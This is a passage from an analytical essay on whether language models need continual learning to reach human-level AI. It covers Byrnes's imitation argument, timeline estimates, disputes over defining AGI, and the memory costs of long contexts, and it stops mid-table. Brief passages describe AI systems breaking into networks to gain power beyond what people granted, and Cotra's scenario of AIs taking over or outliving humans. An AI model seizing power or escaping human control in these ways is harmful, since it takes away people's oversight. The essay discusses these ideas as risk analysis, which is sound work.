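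In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what learning from text leaves out. They invented a game called FLUX with written rules and turned those rules into a simulator that tracks the exact position. Reinforcement-learning agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games. Language models playing from text won 11%, made illegal moves and lost track of the position. The researchers attribute these failures to the accumulation of small errors. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 37%.

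The comparison was lopsided, though, because the winning agents had practised the game and received its exact state, while the language models had neither advantage. The result shows that keeping track of the state helps a lot in this game, but not that a language model needs a new design to do it. A harness could keep the state in a file. Perhaps a coding agent could even write the simulator, since the written rules were enough to build one.

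### Copying what a learner does

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published a narrower argument, about whether a system can pick up someone else's ability to learn by imitating what they do. It bears directly on the hope that a frozen model could go on learning indefinitely from its context window. The argument goes as follows:

1. A learning algorithm needs a procedure for choosing the next action and a rule for permanently changing the weights so that later actions are better. The deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error, has both.
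2. Suppose someone records a deep Q network as it learns the game Breakout, from random play to expertise over a million rounds. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each of its moves.
3. They freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes grants that it may copy the moves in the recording very well.
4. To keep improving after the recording ends, as the original would, the transformer must reproduce the effect of millions of further weight changes. Its own weights can't change, so it has to do this with only the temporary activity inside the network as it reads its context.
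5. An ideal imitator that searched through every possible program would find the original's learning algorithm and run it. A real transformer can only settle on the closest match among the things a transformer can compute, and Byrnes doesn't expect that to include an entirely different large-scale learning algorithm.
6. The only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to take them. Anyone who does so is running the original learning algorithm and is no longer imitating it.

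Byrnes applies this to people with an imaginary student. A language model can imitate the student both before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because people at both stages have written plenty of text. Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a field nobody has written about. He also imagines sealing Amodei's country of geniuses inside its data center for the equivalent of a hundred years. He thinks human geniuses would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows. He thinks future models might keep up with people over a single minute, because people learn very little in that time.

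Some published experiments appear to contradict him. In a line of research called algorithm distillation, researchers train transformers on records of other programs learning, and report that the transformers can then learn new tasks in context with their weights frozen. Byrnes thinks these papers confuse learning a solution with learning how to find solutions. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video-game boss may then beat it in five minutes, but they have learned only the friend's solution. He suggests ending the training records well before the original program reaches its best performance, then checking whether the transformer improves beyond anything in them. This is a good test. He had found no paper that passed it, but he had read only three, so one may exist.

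Byrnes says his argument doesn't show that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. He takes no position here on whether today's models owe their abilities mainly to imitation. He also leaves open whether developers could turn the later stages of training into a genuine continual-learning algorithm, though he believes they can't.

Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that developers now train models by reinforcement as well as imitation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights by trial and error, as it did for the deep Q network. One reader observed that every new model is a continual learner in this sense until the developer freezes it. This is a fair objection to calling current models mere imitators, but a frozen model's weights still don't change. Byrnes holds that reinforcement can't install a large-scale learning algorithm either, because after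 release the model would still have to run that algorithm with fixed weights. The objection is stronger as a claim about degree. If training rewards a model for finishing very long tasks, it also rewards whatever helps the model learn during them. Experiments are needed to show how far that can go, and Byrnes's six steps don't quantify it.

Periodic fine-tuning is a more serious challenge because it changes the weights. One of Byrnes's critics had long shared his view that learning in the context window is not enough, but admitted that this view had mostly led to bad predictions. The critic now leaned towards betting that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, would be sufficient. Byrnes agrees that self-distillation, the method Patel discussed, would count as real continual learning by the standards of his argument, but he doubts it would get very far. He expects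 that a closed group of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader pointed to a new mathematical system as a sign that such a loop might work, Byrnes answered that the system depended on software that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such software existed. He left the question open, to be settled with time.

His argument therefore weakens the case for only one of the two remedies that Patel's critics and allies have proposed. It is a strong reason to doubt that learning within the session can replace years of experience. He offers only his expectation against the other remedy, moving experience into the weights. That expectation may be right, but the six steps do not support it.

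### A memory that corrects itself

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook from the same month, defines intelligence as the ability to develop new memory, or knowledge, and to correct what is already there. By this definition, memorising a fixed collection of data can't amount to general intelligence, however large the collection. A frozen language model holds an enormous amount of memory, but the developer's training process, not the model, built and corrected it.

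The book supports this with a comparison from biology. Early life learned only as species, through random mutation and selection, and stored the results in genes, which the book calls nature's pre-trained large models. This was slow and inefficient, and individuals learned little. Nervous systems, which appeared some 550 to 600 million years ago, let individuals learn within their own lifetimes. More advanced species came to rely less on inheritance and more on learning after birth. Buchanan and colleagues remark that language models today are evolving in a way uncannily like early life.

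Amodei's own comparison of training with evolution leads him to the opposite conclusion, that the context window can handle learning within a lifetime. They disagree about whether in-context learning counts as that kind of learning, which a comparison with biology can't settle.

The book's engineering proposal is a closed loop inside the learner. An encoder turns a piece of data x, such as a photograph, into a compact internal code z. A decoder turns the code back into a reconstruction x̂. In the design the book calls closed-loop transcription, the reconstruction then goes through the encoder again and gives another code, ẑ:

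x → z → x̂ → ẑ

If the memory is good, z and ẑ match. During training, the encoder changes to make any mismatch larger and easier to detect, while the decoder changes to remove it. The system can therefore keep finding errors in its own memory as new data arrive, without a person to label the data or mark mistakes. The book applies this design to learning one class of data after another and to learning from a continuous stream of single examples.

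That would remove one of the jobs that people now do for AI systems. But the loop corrects only what its sensor measures, which here is whether the memory is faithful to the data. A model could perfectly remember every clip Patel has posted without learning which ones his audience enjoyed. To learn that, it needs results from outside, which System B handles.

### Remembering a lesson and generalising from it

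Most of these repairs would not resolve an objection from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. He says that models generalise much worse than people do, meaning that what they learn from one case carries over to fewer others.

Persistent updates alone would not fix this, because a lesson can last and still apply to very few cases. Take a job with 10,000 different situations, and suppose for simplicity that no two corrections overlap. The number of corrections a learner needs is then

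situations in the job ÷ situations that one correction covers

If a job involves 10,000 different situations, a person who learns to handle 500 of them from each correction needs 20 corrections, while a model that learns to handle 5 from each needs 2,000. These numbers stay the same even if both remember every correction perfectly. After being told that a clip starts too slowly, a model with perfect memory will never open that kind of clip slowly again, but it may still open other kinds slowly.

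A reader of Astral Codex Ten worked out what it would be like to employ a learner a hundred times slower than a person. A task that a new colleague grasps after five or ten demonstrations would take the learner 500 to 1,000, and it might need 200 corrections to change a habit. The reader concluded that nobody could work with it. That is probably right when one workplace teaches one agent, though pooling lessons across copies would ease the problem for skills that many jobs share.

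Poor generalisation is also a problem for the proposed replacements. Dupoux and colleagues call System B notoriously inefficient with its attempts, and hope that help from System A will make up for it. They suggest testing this by measuring, for example, how many attempts an agent needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech it must hear to learn a language as well as a child does. If a language model with added loops did well on the same tests, most of the case for a different learner would disappear, whatever the model's internal design.

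### Whether a new paradigm means a long wait

People who think AI needs a new paradigm often conclude that human-level AI is a long way off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this doesn't follow. He grants for the sake of argument that language models will never reach human level, and asks how big the missing discovery would have to be. LeCun would keep deep learning, the general method of training large neural networks, but not language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine insights from deep learning with something else. So Alexander considers a discovery as big as the transformer, which dates from 2017, and one as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

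He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted t years can expect to last about t more. In 2026 that means nine more years until a discovery on the scale of the transformer, and sixteen until one on the scale of deep learning. He puts the chance at 25% that they come within three and five years respectively. A standard formula for the rule gives the same results:

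P(wait is shorter than y years) = y ÷ (t + y)

Setting this to 25% gives y = t ÷ 3, which is 3 years for t = 9 and about 5 for t = 16. The formula also yields the rest of the distribution, which Alexander doesn't spell out:

| | As big as the transformer (t = 9) | As big as deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance it comes within | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% chance it comes within | 9 years | 16 years |
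| 75% chance it comes within | 27 years | 48 years |
| Chance of waiting more than 20 years | 31% | 44% |

The table supports Alexander's main point that someone who is sure AI needs a new paradigm still has no grounds for ruling out the next five years. But the rule gives just as much weight to very long waits, so it is also compatible with Dupoux and colleagues' guess of decades. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer neural networks, the rule would have given even odds of the next landmark on Alexander's list by 1985, but it came in 2010. The formula puts the chance of a wait that long at about one in five, so this doesn't refute the rule, but it shows how little the rule narrows the forecast. The result also assumes that only one discovery is needed. If AI needs both a System M and a cure for poor generalisation, and one has to come before the other, the waits add up.

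Alexander considers his figures an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI systems will increasingly help them. More researchers shorten the wait if they are looking for the new paradigm, but he also argues that the big laboratories won't risk alternatives while making language models larger keeps producing gains. Some of his readers gave a commercial reason to expect laboratories to avoid continual learning in particular. They argued that a laboratory that releases a new model every couple of months has little use for one that improves slowly on the job, and that each customer's private version would have to start again after every upgrade. Another reader thought the companies were already working hard on every available approach. If Alexander is right about the laboratories, much of the growing workforce is not looking for a new paradigm,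 and the serious search may not begin until progress stalls.

When that happens, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try out existing proposals, after which progress resumes. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time was spent building up computing power, which now exists. This is the weakest part of his case, at least for the learners in this section. The transformer could use extra computing power immediately because the text to train it on already existed. Oak Lab's agents are supposed to learn from their own experience, and they can't get a year of office experience in less than a year. Many copies could work in many offices at once, but a thousand agents with one year of experience each would not have learned what a single agent learns in its tenth year. Dupoux and colleagues would avoid this delay by using simulated lifetimes,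 but somebody first has to build the simulators.

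## The case that human level is the wrong milestone

Some researchers hope to build AI that can do roughly everything a human can by adding feedback loops to language models, and others by replacing those models with a new kind of learner. A third group doubts that this is a sensible goal, or that anyone would notice when it was reached.

Critics tend to conflate four objections. First, machines improve at different skills at different speeds, so they will never match people in every skill at the same time. Second, nobody has settled which humans to compare machines with, what tools to allow, or how much the work may cost. Third, some abilities will matter long before machines have all of them. Fourth, reaching human level may have no immediate effect. Someone can accept any one of these objections and reject the rest, so each needs to be tested separately.

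### Skills that improve at different rates

Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that if an AI's skills develop independently, it will be far past human level at many of them by the time it has every human skill. A "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than any person at arithmetic. She thought the term misleading because it suggests a machine that competes with people as an equal, when most people would call the actual machine superhuman.

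The result can be lopsided. Suppose a typical professional scores 100 on each of five skills, and an AI system gains a fixed number of points a year on each.

| Skill | Score now | Gain per year | Years until it reaches 100 | Score after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 200 | 20 | Already there | 600 |
| Writing code | 90 | 10 | 1 | 290 |
| Drafting reports | 80 | 10 | 2 | 280 |
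| Running a project | 50 | 10 | 5 | 250 |
| Learning a new job | 20 | 4 | 20 | 100 |

The system matches the professional at everything after 20 years, when its slowest skill arrives. If s is the score now and r the yearly gain, the date is

T = the largest value of (100 − s) ÷ r among the skills still below 100

Doubling the rate of progress in the first four skills doesn't change T, but doubling it in the last one cuts T to 10 years. If "human level" instead means an average of 100 across the five skills, the system reaches it in about 13 months.

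The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that people once had some excuse for ignoring the differences between rival definitions of AGI. If AI had progressed smoothly from preschooler to high schooler to PhD graduate, it might have met them all at about the same time. Real progress has been much less even. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with mathematical proofs that software can verify. It also describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months.

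Grace's argument depends on the skills being independent, but the last one in the table, learning, probably isn't. A system that learns well can fill its other gaps, so T could arrive soon after a breakthrough in learning, instead of decades after the other skills. The system would still be far ahead of people at recalling facts, so Grace's warning about the even footing holds. Uneven progress makes the milestone hard to picture and hard to predict from average scores, but the milestone still exists because T is a definite date.

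AI Impacts rejected an alternative definition that lets an AI's strengths make up for its weaknesses and calls it human-level when it is as valuable overall as a person. Its reason was that companies already pay more for some machines than for a human, so by that standard a microscope might count as superhuman.

### Which human, with which tools

The table also assumed a "typical professional". In chess, where people and programs share one rating scale, Elo, the date when computers reached human level varies by half a century depending on which human is the standard. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 points and the best human rating on record at 2,882. Programs had reached 800 by 1957, according to a chart whose own sources AI Impacts could not find. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which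 could also count as reaching human level, but no program had a higher rating than the best human until 2006.

The human range isn't this wide in every field. AI Impacts estimates that programs took more than 30 years to cross it in the board game Go and about 20 in the video game StarCraft, but only three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's at classifying images. These figures bear on an old dispute about whether "human level" is a point or a broad band. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a sliver of the whole scale, which would mean that AI passes through the human range very quickly.

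Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, took the board games as evidence that general AI would need some time to get from the least skilled paid work to AI research. She also gave a reason it might be quicker. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, whereas her very rough estimate for human brains was 300 points per doubling of size. Climbing from 800 to 2,882 Elo through hardware alone would take 35 to 69 doublings at the chess programs' rate and about seven at the rate for brains.

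AI Impacts' definitions of human-level AI differ on cost, and quality raises a similar problem. AI Impacts asks what to say if machines replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If the worse haircuts mean the machines aren't human-level, AI could replace all human workers without ever reaching human level. If the machines can still count as human-level, someone has to decide how much worse their work can be.

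Whether an AI is human-level also depends on which tools the human may use. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company whose new human-level AI can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that most people can't either. But anyone with a pocket calculator can do the multiplication in a few seconds.

The same choice arises on the machine's side. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. That difference is more interesting than either score to anyone asking what feedback loops add, but it also means that the model alone doesn't have a level. Some people think models are already intelligent enough and need only the right harness. Todd argues in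 *Do we already have AGI?* that building the harness is a large part of the challenge, so there is no AGI until somebody has built it.

Yampolskiy makes the larger claim that humans are not general at all. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and he uses an example from Yann LeCun to show that humans can't. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun thinks that if a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random order, the child would never learn to see properly, although no information would be missing. Human brains suit the problems that human ancestors faced.

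This separates two targets that people often treat as one. A system could be very general without being good at the things people are good at. Yampolskiy also concludes that AGI, as he defines it, is the same thing as superintelligence, and that this settles the debate about how quickly the second would follow the first. But a definition can't determine how many years it would take to get from a machine that equals people to one that can learn anything learnable, which is the interesting gap.

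Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the missing yardstick into a formal result. He writes the claim that a system A is an AGI as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where T is a set of tasks, μ describes how often each task comes up, Π is the method of scoring and B is a budget of computing power, memory, examples, time and tools. Without the four items after the bar, he argues, the claim is undefined rather than false.

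To see how much μ matters, take a system that scores 0.9 on tasks with written instructions and 0.3 on tasks that depend on unwritten local knowledge, and a person who scores 0.7 on both. If a share w of the work comes with written instructions, the system averages

0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

which is above 0.7 only when w is more than two thirds. In an insurance office where w is 0.8, the system beats the person by 0.78 to 0.7. In a podcast studio where w is 0.5, it loses by 0.6 to 0.7.

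Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can take the property away, as moving w from 67% to 66% does in the example. But any pass mark has this feature, including a driving test's, and driving tests are still useful. He also proves that no computer procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely, which means that none can give the right answer about every possible system. A good estimate for a single system is still possible. If everyone agrees on μ, a random sample of 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks will usually show its success rate to within about three percentage points.

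The requirement to state the tasks, their mix, the scoring and the budget is the part of this case that holds up. Most public claims about human-level AI fail to meet it, though a careful one could.

### Abilities that matter before the full set arrives

Suppose an AI takes over a share f of the work in a research project and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then goes faster by a factor of

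1 ÷ (1 − f)

This is a case of Amdahl's law from computer engineering. Research goes twice as fast when f is 50% and five times as fast when f is 80%, even though the AI still can't do the remaining fifth of the job. Few people would call that system human-level, but a field moving five times as fast would be very different.

Yampolskiy argues that an AI could be dangerous without being general, because it only has to be better than humans in a few strategic areas. For example, an AI that can break into computer networks unaided could shut down a hospital even if it couldn't care for patients.

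An AI also doesn't need the skills people use to get the same result. Early chess programs beat strong players by searching through enormous numbers of positions, though they probably judged any single position less well than a master would. Conversely, an amateur has beaten superhuman Go programs by exploiting a blind spot that no comparable human player would have. A list of human skills that AI lacks is therefore reassuring only if the feared outcome depends on those skills.

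How far this argument goes depends on the concern. Human level is a poor guide for concerns about hacking or faster research, and waiting for it means waiting too long. It is more useful for concerns about permanent mass unemployment, because people who lose work to machines can move to other work as long as there is some that machines can't do. Only an AI with something close to the full human range of abilities would remove that option, so Toner links massive and irrecoverable job loss to AI that is as adaptable as humans.

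### Whether anything happens on the day

*AGI is not a milestone* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, AI Snake Oil, 2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Building the bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion leaves no doubt about whether the bomb works. The bomb also had immediate consequences, since it helped to end a war and changed the balance of power between countries.

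Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be the opposite in both respects. No level of ability has special significance, so there is nothing to observe. The economic effects depend on new laws and norms, and on businesses developing products, training staff and reorganising their work. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and was remarkable for how long it lasted.

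Narayanan and Kapoor make a parallel argument about losing control of AI, based on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what people connect it to. Proving a theorem takes only capability, but ordering laboratory supplies also takes an account and permission to spend. Since people can refuse permission to any system, however capable, they see no critical level of capability at which human control becomes impossible. The distinction is useful, but a system could use some capabilities to gain power. For example, a system that is good enough at breaking into computers may not need anyone to give it an account.

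Events in September 2026 support the claim that the arrival of AGI, unlike a nuclear test, is hard to observe. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Other people disagreed that AGI had arrived.

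A declaration of AGI once had a practical consequence under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) cites reports that the two companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. According to Huxiu, a fixed term has since replaced the AGI clause. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

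The argument about slow effects is less secure. Past technologies spread slowly through the whole economy, but the AI industry may adopt its own products much faster. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. AI companies are already trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. If they succeed, AI could improve very quickly while hospitals and law firms are still learning to use earlier versions.

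The formula for research speed shows why this might feel like a sudden jump. Raising f from 50% to 80% increases the speed-up from 2x to 5x, while the much smaller step from 95% to 99% increases it from 20x to 100x. At 100%, people no longer limit the speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer fits the same formula. Some research time goes to work that a cleverer researcher can't speed up, such as running expensive experiments and collecting real-world data. If this work takes up a fifth of the time, automating everything else can make research at most five times as fast. If it takes up a hundredth, the limit is 100 times. Nobody has a reliable figure for this share, which determines whether the result is a strong acceleration or a discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about the share. They accept that AI systems improving their successors could bring some discontinuities,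 and they want early warning systems for this.

Even if there were a real break, the milestone to watch for would be the automation of AI research, not human level. Narayanan and Kapoor think either could come well before the other. The two milestones would arrive close together only if the last few per cent of a researcher's work requires nearly everything else a person can do, including learning from a colleague's passing remark which experiment is worth running.

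### What the goal does to research

A milestone can influence people's work even if nobody reaches it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the goal of AGI has been bad for AI research, and they describe six problems that talk of AGI makes worse.

Some of these come from vagueness. People who use the same word assume they share a goal. A vague goal also makes results hard to refute, for example when researchers credit a model with "imagination" because it links objects to their surroundings. Generality also lets developers postpone deciding what a system is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a product meant to do anything has no standard conditions.

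The other problems concern who chooses the goals and why. Defining intelligence involves judgements about which behaviour is desirable, but researchers may present these as purely technical. Ideas can then win support because of money, fashion or luck. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of deep learning, which the field neglected for decades while industry funded expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Because AGI research is so expensive, a few companies set goals for technology that would affect everyone, often without consulting people in the professions they hope to automate.

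The group recommends many specific goals instead of one general one, chosen by more kinds of people. It admits that it can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. But it argues that people like AGI as a goal mainly because it unites the field, which the group wants to avoid.

This position paper doesn't measure how much of the trouble comes from aiming for AGI, and researchers chase high benchmark scores in narrow fields too. The deep learning example works better as a reason to back several approaches at once. If Alexander is right that the big laboratories won't risk alternatives while larger language models keep succeeding, then learners like Oak Lab's are in roughly the position deep learning was once in.

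### Clear from afar, vague close up

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that a destination can be clear from afar but vague close up. A driver leaving Edinburgh can follow the signs to London without knowing exactly where London begins. By this reasoning, even if nobody can define human-level AI, it doesn't follow that there is nothing to prepare for.

Toner agrees that the term AGI was useful when such systems were distant, but thinks it no longer helps. She describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, it distinguished the hope of general systems from programs that could only filter spam or recognise postcodes, and that distinction didn't require a precise definition. In her view, the best systems are now inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others', so a more precise target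 is needed.

The disagreement between the two definitions matters more as human level gets closer. At the start of the five-skill table, the system is about one year from human level on average and 20 years from human level at everything, so the two definitions call for different plans. Thirty years earlier, those dates were about 31 and 50 years away, and most planners could have treated both as "in a few decades".

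A government can fund safety research or hire people who know how to test models based on a rough expectation that AI will become much more capable, but to redesign unemployment insurance it needs to know which jobs will disappear and roughly when. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. A vague term can do that, but if a company declares AGI and the next month looks much like the one before, the public may conclude that the warnings were empty.

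Milan notes in *AGI considered harmful* that many people call AGI ill-specified but still go on to discuss when it will arrive. They may do this out of habit, or because they still find the rough idea informative.

### What could replace it

The mildest reform is to grade systems on a scale, which avoids arguments about a single finishing line. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", modelled on the car industry's levels of self-driving, as a common language for comparing systems and assessing risks. But *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows that the choice of tasks still reflects somebody's values. The levels leave out physical tasks, for example, without explanation, whereas the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Grading also repeats the earlier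 problem at every level, since someone has to decide whether a system qualifies by its average skill or its weakest.

Economic measures don't require a definition of intelligence. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once wrongly believed that burning things released. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) replies that she has mistaken what kind of term it is. OpenAI's 2018 definition is economic: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

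Narayanan and Kapoor like that definition's focus on impact, but they point out that it describes the state of the world, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run trials on patients. They also note that automating a task reduces the task's value, which makes the measure unstable. Suppose an economy has two kinds of work, each worth $50 billion a year, and AI takes over the first so cheaply that its price falls by 90%. If people buy the same amount as before, AI now does

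5 ÷ (5 + 50) ≈ 9%

of the economically valuable work, although it does half of what people used to do.

Thresholds for particular tasks are more concrete. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, calls for tests that are clear, relate directly to real impact and don't allow trick solutions. Exams fail the second requirement, since GPT-4 could pass the bar exam without the memory or reliable reasoning that a lawyer needs. "First published book by an AI" fails the third, because Racter, a simple program, did this in 1984 with a collection of near-nonsense that sold as a curiosity.

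The essay found that real work is "self-polluting" as a test of AI. Suppose a software project receives 100 requests for improvements each month, and AI promptly handles 80 of them. Someone who later tests the AI on the open requests will see only the 20 it couldn't do, and will conclude that it is useless. Counting the share of completed requests that AI handled would work better, but this measures all the AI tools in use together, so it can't be used to assess any one of them. The only two of the essay's proposals that met all its requirements were doing the laundry in a stranger's house and excelling in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition that looks like another exam.

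Toner would choose the threshold according to the change someone expects. Fully automated AI research matters to people who expect an explosion in capability, and conscious AI to people concerned with how humans should treat it. This is sensible, but it builds a prediction into each term. *Is there actually a reason to use the term AGI/ASI anymore* tries to define sharper terms and finds that doing so depends on a theory of which abilities will turn out to be decisive. If that theory is wrong, people will be watching the wrong threshold. Some sharper terms are also still somewhat vague. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* considers a "point of no return", after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI, but notes that they might lose this ability gradually.

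Cotra's own proposed milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep its power stations and chip factories running and go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this to AGI partly because it relates directly to the danger she studies, since AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon stop running too. The milestone also depends on how widely people have deployed robots and AI. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate their supply chains as soon as they can. She admits that there would probably be a period when nobody could tell whether the few remaining human workers were essential. She also thinks AIs might take over while still relying on people for physical work, so she says safety measures shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency.

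Human-level adaptability is the most useful of these thresholds for the dispute about feedback loops, because it directly concerns learning. A tester could give an AI system and a new employee the same unfamiliar job and count how many corrections each needs before the work is good enough. The tester would still have to choose the employee, the tools and a job that the developer hadn't already trained the system to do. A system might also match the employee in the insurance office and fail in the podcast studio.

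## Can notes and long contexts replace learning in the weights?

If a model's weights stay frozen, it can improve at a job only through what its harness saves and feeds back to it. Amodei thinks this may be enough for most jobs, while Byrnes thinks it can't replace years of experience. Researchers tested several versions of the idea in 2026, but none of the tests lasted close to six months.

### What a frozen model can keep

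Suppose a model edits clips for Patel's podcast, and on Monday he tells it that a clip about chip exports starts too slowly. The harness has four main ways to keep that correction.

The simplest approach is to leave the whole conversation in the context window, so the model has Patel's exact words, the clip and everything it tried. But models get worse at using material as the context grows, a problem researchers call context rot. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that performance can drop sharply even within the length a model officially supports, depending on where the relevant passage is in the window.

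Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary. "Patel prefers quicker openings" probably survives, but the clip that prompted it may not, and the loss is permanent unless the harness keeps the original conversation. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises both of the usual schedules for compaction. Waiting until the window is nearly full leaves outdated and mistaken text in the context for many steps. Summarising at fixed intervals may happen halfway through a subtask and delete something the model is about to need.

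The harness can also save short entries in a database, but the model sees an entry only if a search finds it. If the harness filed Patel's correction under chip exports, a search for advice on a clip about Roman history may miss it. As the database grows, newer entries can outrank an old one until it never comes up, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. A search can also return irrelevant entries. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how the model Kimi K2.5 kept working an irrelevant note into its answers, while Claude ignored the same note.

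Finally, the harness can save a procedure for the model to use on the next clip, such as a checklist for openings or a script that trims silence. A procedure takes little space and applies to many clips, but it doesn't record the episode that led to it, so the model may keep using it after it no longer fits. For example, the model may still follow a checklist that specifies fast openings after the audience comes to prefer slower ones.

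With any of these methods, the harness may fail to preserve a lesson, the model may not receive it or may not use it, and using it may not improve the work. Many tests of memory ask the model only to recall a fact, which checks whether the fact was preserved and received. To test whether memory improves the work, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends running the same agent on the same tasks with its accumulated memory and again after a reset.

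People can read, correct and delete notes, which is much harder to do with weights. They can also give the notes to a newer model, though this doesn't always work. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites a finding that one model's notes can make a different model perform worse than having no notes, because they contain the first model's shortcuts along with knowledge of the task. This is a problem when laboratories replace their models every few months.

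### Six months in the context window

The plan that Patel described, to fit six months of work into the context window, takes a great deal of memory. When a model reads a token, each of its layers computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. Later tokens use the key to work out how relevant the earlier token is, and the value to take information from it. The software keeps all the keys and values in a store called the key-value cache, because recomputing them for every new token would be very slow. The size of the cache follows from the design of the model:

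bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 covers the key and the value. A key-value head is one of several sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. For a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, this gives

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB.

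So a single token takes up as much space in the cache as the plain text of a short novel does on a disk.

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes. At an assumed 200 tokens a minute, which is roughly the speed of continuous speech, the job produces 12 million tokens:

12,000,000 × 0.33 MB ≈ 4 TB

An ordinary hard disk can hold 4 TB, but the cache has to be in the fast memory of AI chips while the model runs. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of this memory, so the cache for one worker's six months would fill about 50 of these chips.

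The assumption of 200 tokens a minute could be too high, because many working minutes produce no words, or too low, because a recording of the worker's screen would produce far more. Software agents can also get through text quickly. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one benchmark. If all of that were new text, a 12-million-token window wouldn't hold two problems. However, the figure may count the earlier history again each time the harness sends it. In that case, if each turn adds the same amount, each problem has only about 100,000 tokens of distinct text, and the window would hold more than 100 problems.

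Newer designs greatly reduce the total. The figure of 8 heads already includes one saving, because in many large models 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Without this sharing, the total would be about 31 TB. Developers can also store each number less precisely, or limit most layers to recent text. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list per layer, from which the model recovers the keys and values. In DeepSeek V3 this list has 576 numbers, while the model in the example stores 2,048 per layer.

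| Change to the example model | Cache for 12 million tokens |
|---|---|
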